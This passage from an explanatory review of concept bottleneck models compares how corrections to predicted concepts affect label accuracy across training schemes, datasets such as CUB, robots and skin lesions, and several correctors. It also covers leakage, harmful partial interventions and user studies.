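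Before any correction, the independent model graded slightly worse than the sequential and joint models, with an error of 0.435 against 0.418, so someone choosing a model by its label error would have picked one of the other two. But the independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

Concept error would have given some warning about the joint model with very little weight on the concepts, which got slightly worse when corrected.

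In another comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. The two versions had similar concept and label errors before correction, but corrections helped the linear version less. Koh and colleagues write that it is unclear why.

One possible reason is that a model's label error comes from both wrong concept values and an imperfect rule for combining them. If the wrong values cause most of the error, two rules of different quality can have similar class accuracy. With true concept values, only the rule's errors remain, and a linear layer may not be able to represent how the severity grade depends on combinations of concepts. Testing each label predictor on true concept values would reveal these errors before anyone corrects concepts by hand.

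Koh and colleagues conclude that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to determine how well corrections will work. They add that average concept accuracy may hide differences between concepts that affect the result.

### Birds and skin images

Of the three training schemes, the joint bird model had the best class accuracy and the best concept accuracy, but it was the only one that corrections didn't improve. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is their percentile rule, which is a rather arbitrary way to enter a value. When they trained a joint model whose label predictor took probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but class accuracy before correction was lower.

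Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the gains for the other bird models are optimistic, because they depend on people never misjudging a concept and on all birds of a species looking alike. With class-level labels, a fully corrected list of concepts is enough to identify the species. A person describing only what the photograph shows would supply something closer to the instance-level labels, which identify the species of far fewer birds.

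*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that corrections generally help independently trained models most. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with 48 concepts, corrections raised the label error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts were corrected first. The paper suggests that the listed concepts may be too limited for the task, so replacing the predicted concept scores with 0s and 1s removes information that the label predictor needs.

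### The energy-based model under correction

Xu and colleagues corrected increasing shares of the concepts on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA and measured all three accuracies. At every share, the ECBM had higher concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy than the other models. Its class accuracy was lower than that of the standard CBM and the CEM.

Before any correction, the ECBM scored highest on all three measures on CUB, so they gave no sign that corrections would improve its labels less.

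Xu and colleagues explain that the CBM and the CEM have strict bottlenecks, so even a few correct concepts can greatly improve their labels. This explanation fits the CBM better than the CEM, whose vectors can carry other information about the image. They add that the CEM was trained with RandInt, which replaces randomly chosen concepts with their true values, so its label predictor had already been trained on corrected concepts. The ECBM was trained without RandInt. They also say that class accuracy is not the ECBM's main purpose.

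The two concept scores are harder to interpret after corrections, because they count the corrected concepts as right. If someone corrects a random half of the concepts of a CBM with 96.4% concept accuracy, the score rises to 98.2% even though the model's predictions for the other half haven't changed. Accuracy on the uncorrected concepts would better test whether the ECBM uses one correction to fix other concepts.

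### Robots with known concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues tested corrections on their robot task, where they know the rule that produces the labels. For each robot, they estimated how likely a correction was to change the predicted type, and intervened only if this probability was above 20%. They supplied true values for up to one concept, up to three, or all of them.

The table gives class accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when the concept list includes every feature except elbows. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

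| Model | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

The CBM was about three points behind the ECBM before corrections, but after them it was ahead of every other model, including the ordinary network. Nearly all of its gain came from the first correction.

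The main reason is that the CBM's detector recognises knees no better than chance in these small pictures. If all combinations of features are equally common, the best rule for this concept list depends on knees for 31% of the robots. For those robots, the rule is right 78% of the time when given the true value for knees and 50% of the time when given a coin flip instead. Over all robots, that is a difference of nearly nine percentage points, slightly more than the CBM gained.

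Overall concept accuracy would have indicated how much there was to correct, because it can't be higher than the accuracy of the worst concept, here about 50%. Concept accuracy could still have been as high as 93%, since knees are only one of seven concepts.

The version of a model with higher class accuracy before corrections can also be the less accurate one after them. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a second CBM whose weight for knees could not be negative. A practitioner might add this rule because knees occur in both types of robot and the detector can't recognise them. The true weight is negative, so the rule set the model's weight to zero. The restricted CBM was more accurate than the original before corrections because it ignored the detector's useless knee score. Correcting every concept then added only one or two points to its accuracy, compared with about eight for the original,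 which ended up more accurate.

The same thing happened in the version of the task where most robots are Glorps. Before any corrections, the probabilistic CBM scored higher than the standard CBM because it labelled every robot a Glorp. With all concepts corrected, the standard CBM reached 97.3% and the probabilistic one 91.6%. The probabilistic model learns its "present" and "absent" vectors only by detecting concepts, so when it can't detect a concept, the two vectors are almost the same and correcting that concept changes very little.

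Corrections also raised class accuracy from 77.6% for the CBM whose list lacks a general concept for pointy feet. But its accuracy stayed below the ordinary network's even with every concept correct, and this could not have been predicted from either concept score.

The label predictor can also limit what corrections achieve. With a target of 99% accuracy on the Sudoku boards, the CBM labelled fewer boards without help at the lower resolution than at the higher one. When people verified every concept of the boards it had left to them, it labelled 88.5% at both resolutions. The corrections removed the difference in concept detection, but the label predictor was still uncertain about boards that broke only a few constraints.

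### Corrections that change no value

Correcting concepts greatly reduced class accuracy when the concept labels came from CLIP. Skirzyński and colleagues kept the list with separate foot types but used a label-free CBM, with CLIP labeling the concepts. Supplying the true concept values reduced its class accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8% after one concept, 57.3% after three and 53.6% after all of them. The two types of robot are equally common, so the fully corrected model did little better than guessing.

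The cause is leakage. Confirming a concept replaces its unrounded score with a 1, and the label predictor was using that score to tell the classes apart, as with the two yellow-breasted species described earlier.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared supplying true values with supplying the model's own yes/no answers, as in the test described earlier. The table gives the change in class accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections.

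| Concept list | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, all features except elbows | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Hand-made, separate foot types | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Separate foot types, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words chosen with CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With the CLIP labels, about three quarters of the loss occurred without any concept changing between "present" and "absent". Concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy can't reflect that part because both use rounded answers. They could have helped predict the rest only if someone had compared the model's answers with human annotations instead of CLIP's labels.

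Class accuracy did not predict problems with correcting concepts by hand on real images either. Skirzyński and colleagues compared CBMs trained on human annotations with label-free CBMs on Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images that clinicians annotated with seven concepts, and on 25 bird species from CUB with instance-level labels.

| Images | Concept labels | No correction | Up to 1 concept | All concepts |
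|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Label-free | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds | Crowdworkers | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | Label-free | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

On the skin lesions, the two models had almost the same class accuracy before corrections but responded to them in opposite ways. On the birds, the label-free model was 45 points more accurate before corrections but 26 points less accurate after them. The bird figures come from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

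Corrections had almost no effect on the CEM's accuracy on the machine-made robot lists. With the CLIP labels, for example, its accuracy stayed at 84.8% whether people corrected none or all of its concepts. This is not much of an advantage, because its concepts had so little influence on the label that only about 5% of the robots qualified for a correction.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CUB when they set every concept to its true value and then to a wrong one. The CEM gained less from the true values than the standard CBM did. Their own model, LDCBM, gained nearly as much as the standard CBM and lost more than the CEM from the wrong values. They take large changes in both cases as a sign that the label depends on the concepts, but note that LDCBM's larger bottleneck might also explain them.

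### Two correctors with the same accuracy

People make mistakes too, and hiring experts is expensive, so Skirzyński and colleagues compared two imperfect correctors on the hand-made concept lists. A simulated expert was right 80% of the time on every concept. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered each concept question from a larger picture of the robot and was right about 80% of the time overall.

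The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given, and the language model's gave it 11%. The language model made most of its errors on knees, the concept that needed correcting most often, which it got right only half the time.

To check this, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers on knees and left the other answers unchanged. The table gives the CBM's class accuracy with the list that omits only elbows. Without corrections, this accuracy was 84.5%.

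| Corrector | Up to 1 concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's knee answers | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's knee answers | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Swapping the answers on one concept almost exactly swapped the results. The expert also helped more by correcting one concept than by correcting all of them. The CBM probably detects some of the other concepts correctly more than 80% of the time, so the expert's answers would replace some correct values with wrong ones.

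Concept accuracy applies to correctors as well as models. Here it was about 80% for both the expert and the language model, so it didn't reveal the problem. Overall concept accuracy would barely have helped. If errors are independent, the expert gets all seven concepts right for 21% of robots, and the language model, with 50% accuracy on knees and about 85% on each of the others, does so for 19%. Comparing each corrector with the bottleneck model one concept at a time would have revealed the problem.

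### Harm from partial corrections

Few people would check 112 concepts for every photograph, so most real corrections would be partial. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

$\mathcal{R}_S$ is the model's expected label loss after someone replaces the concepts in S with their true values, and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is its loss with no corrections. If $\mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is positive, the corrections made the label predictions worse. Partial corrections are worth examining separately because they can lower accuracy even when correcting every concept raises it. On the robots, one correction lowered the ECBM's class accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, while correcting everything raised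 it to 91.0%. Once someone intervenes, the ECBM predicts the label from its concepts, most of which are still uncorrected after the first intervention.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed sufficiency and localisation as conditions for benign leakage, co-wrote the paper, which proves that these conditions don't rule out harm. Correcting a concept can raise the loss by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any margin, however small.

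Suppose the label is whether a concept is present, which is true for half of the inputs, and the model gets the concept wrong 10% of the time. The model also has one extra unit, which is 1 exactly when the concept prediction is wrong. The label predictor reverses the concept prediction whenever this unit is 1, so every label is right. If someone corrects the wrong concept predictions but the extra unit stays the same, the label predictor reverses the corrected values too, and class accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Both conditions hold exactly in this example.

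Verghese and colleagues also found that training a model to do well when every concept is correct, as Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed, reduces the harm from correcting all the concepts but doesn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They added a second training loss that penalises any rise in the label loss as more concepts become correct. Using both losses made partial corrections do harm less often and less severely, without reducing concept or class accuracy.

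### Studies with people

Most of these experiments simulate the person who makes the corrections, but *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. Participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. Each CBM had only six concepts, to keep the task manageable.

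Each participant classified ten items with no help, the model's label, its label and concepts, or its label and concepts that they could change. On the emails, accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the label alone and 83% with concepts, whether or not people could change them. Accuracy did not differ significantly overall between the three kinds of help. But when the model's label was wrong, people who saw concepts that they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

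From two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs, and especially the option to change concepts, help people only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. Class accuracy can't account for the difference between the tasks, because in both studies the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten that each person saw.
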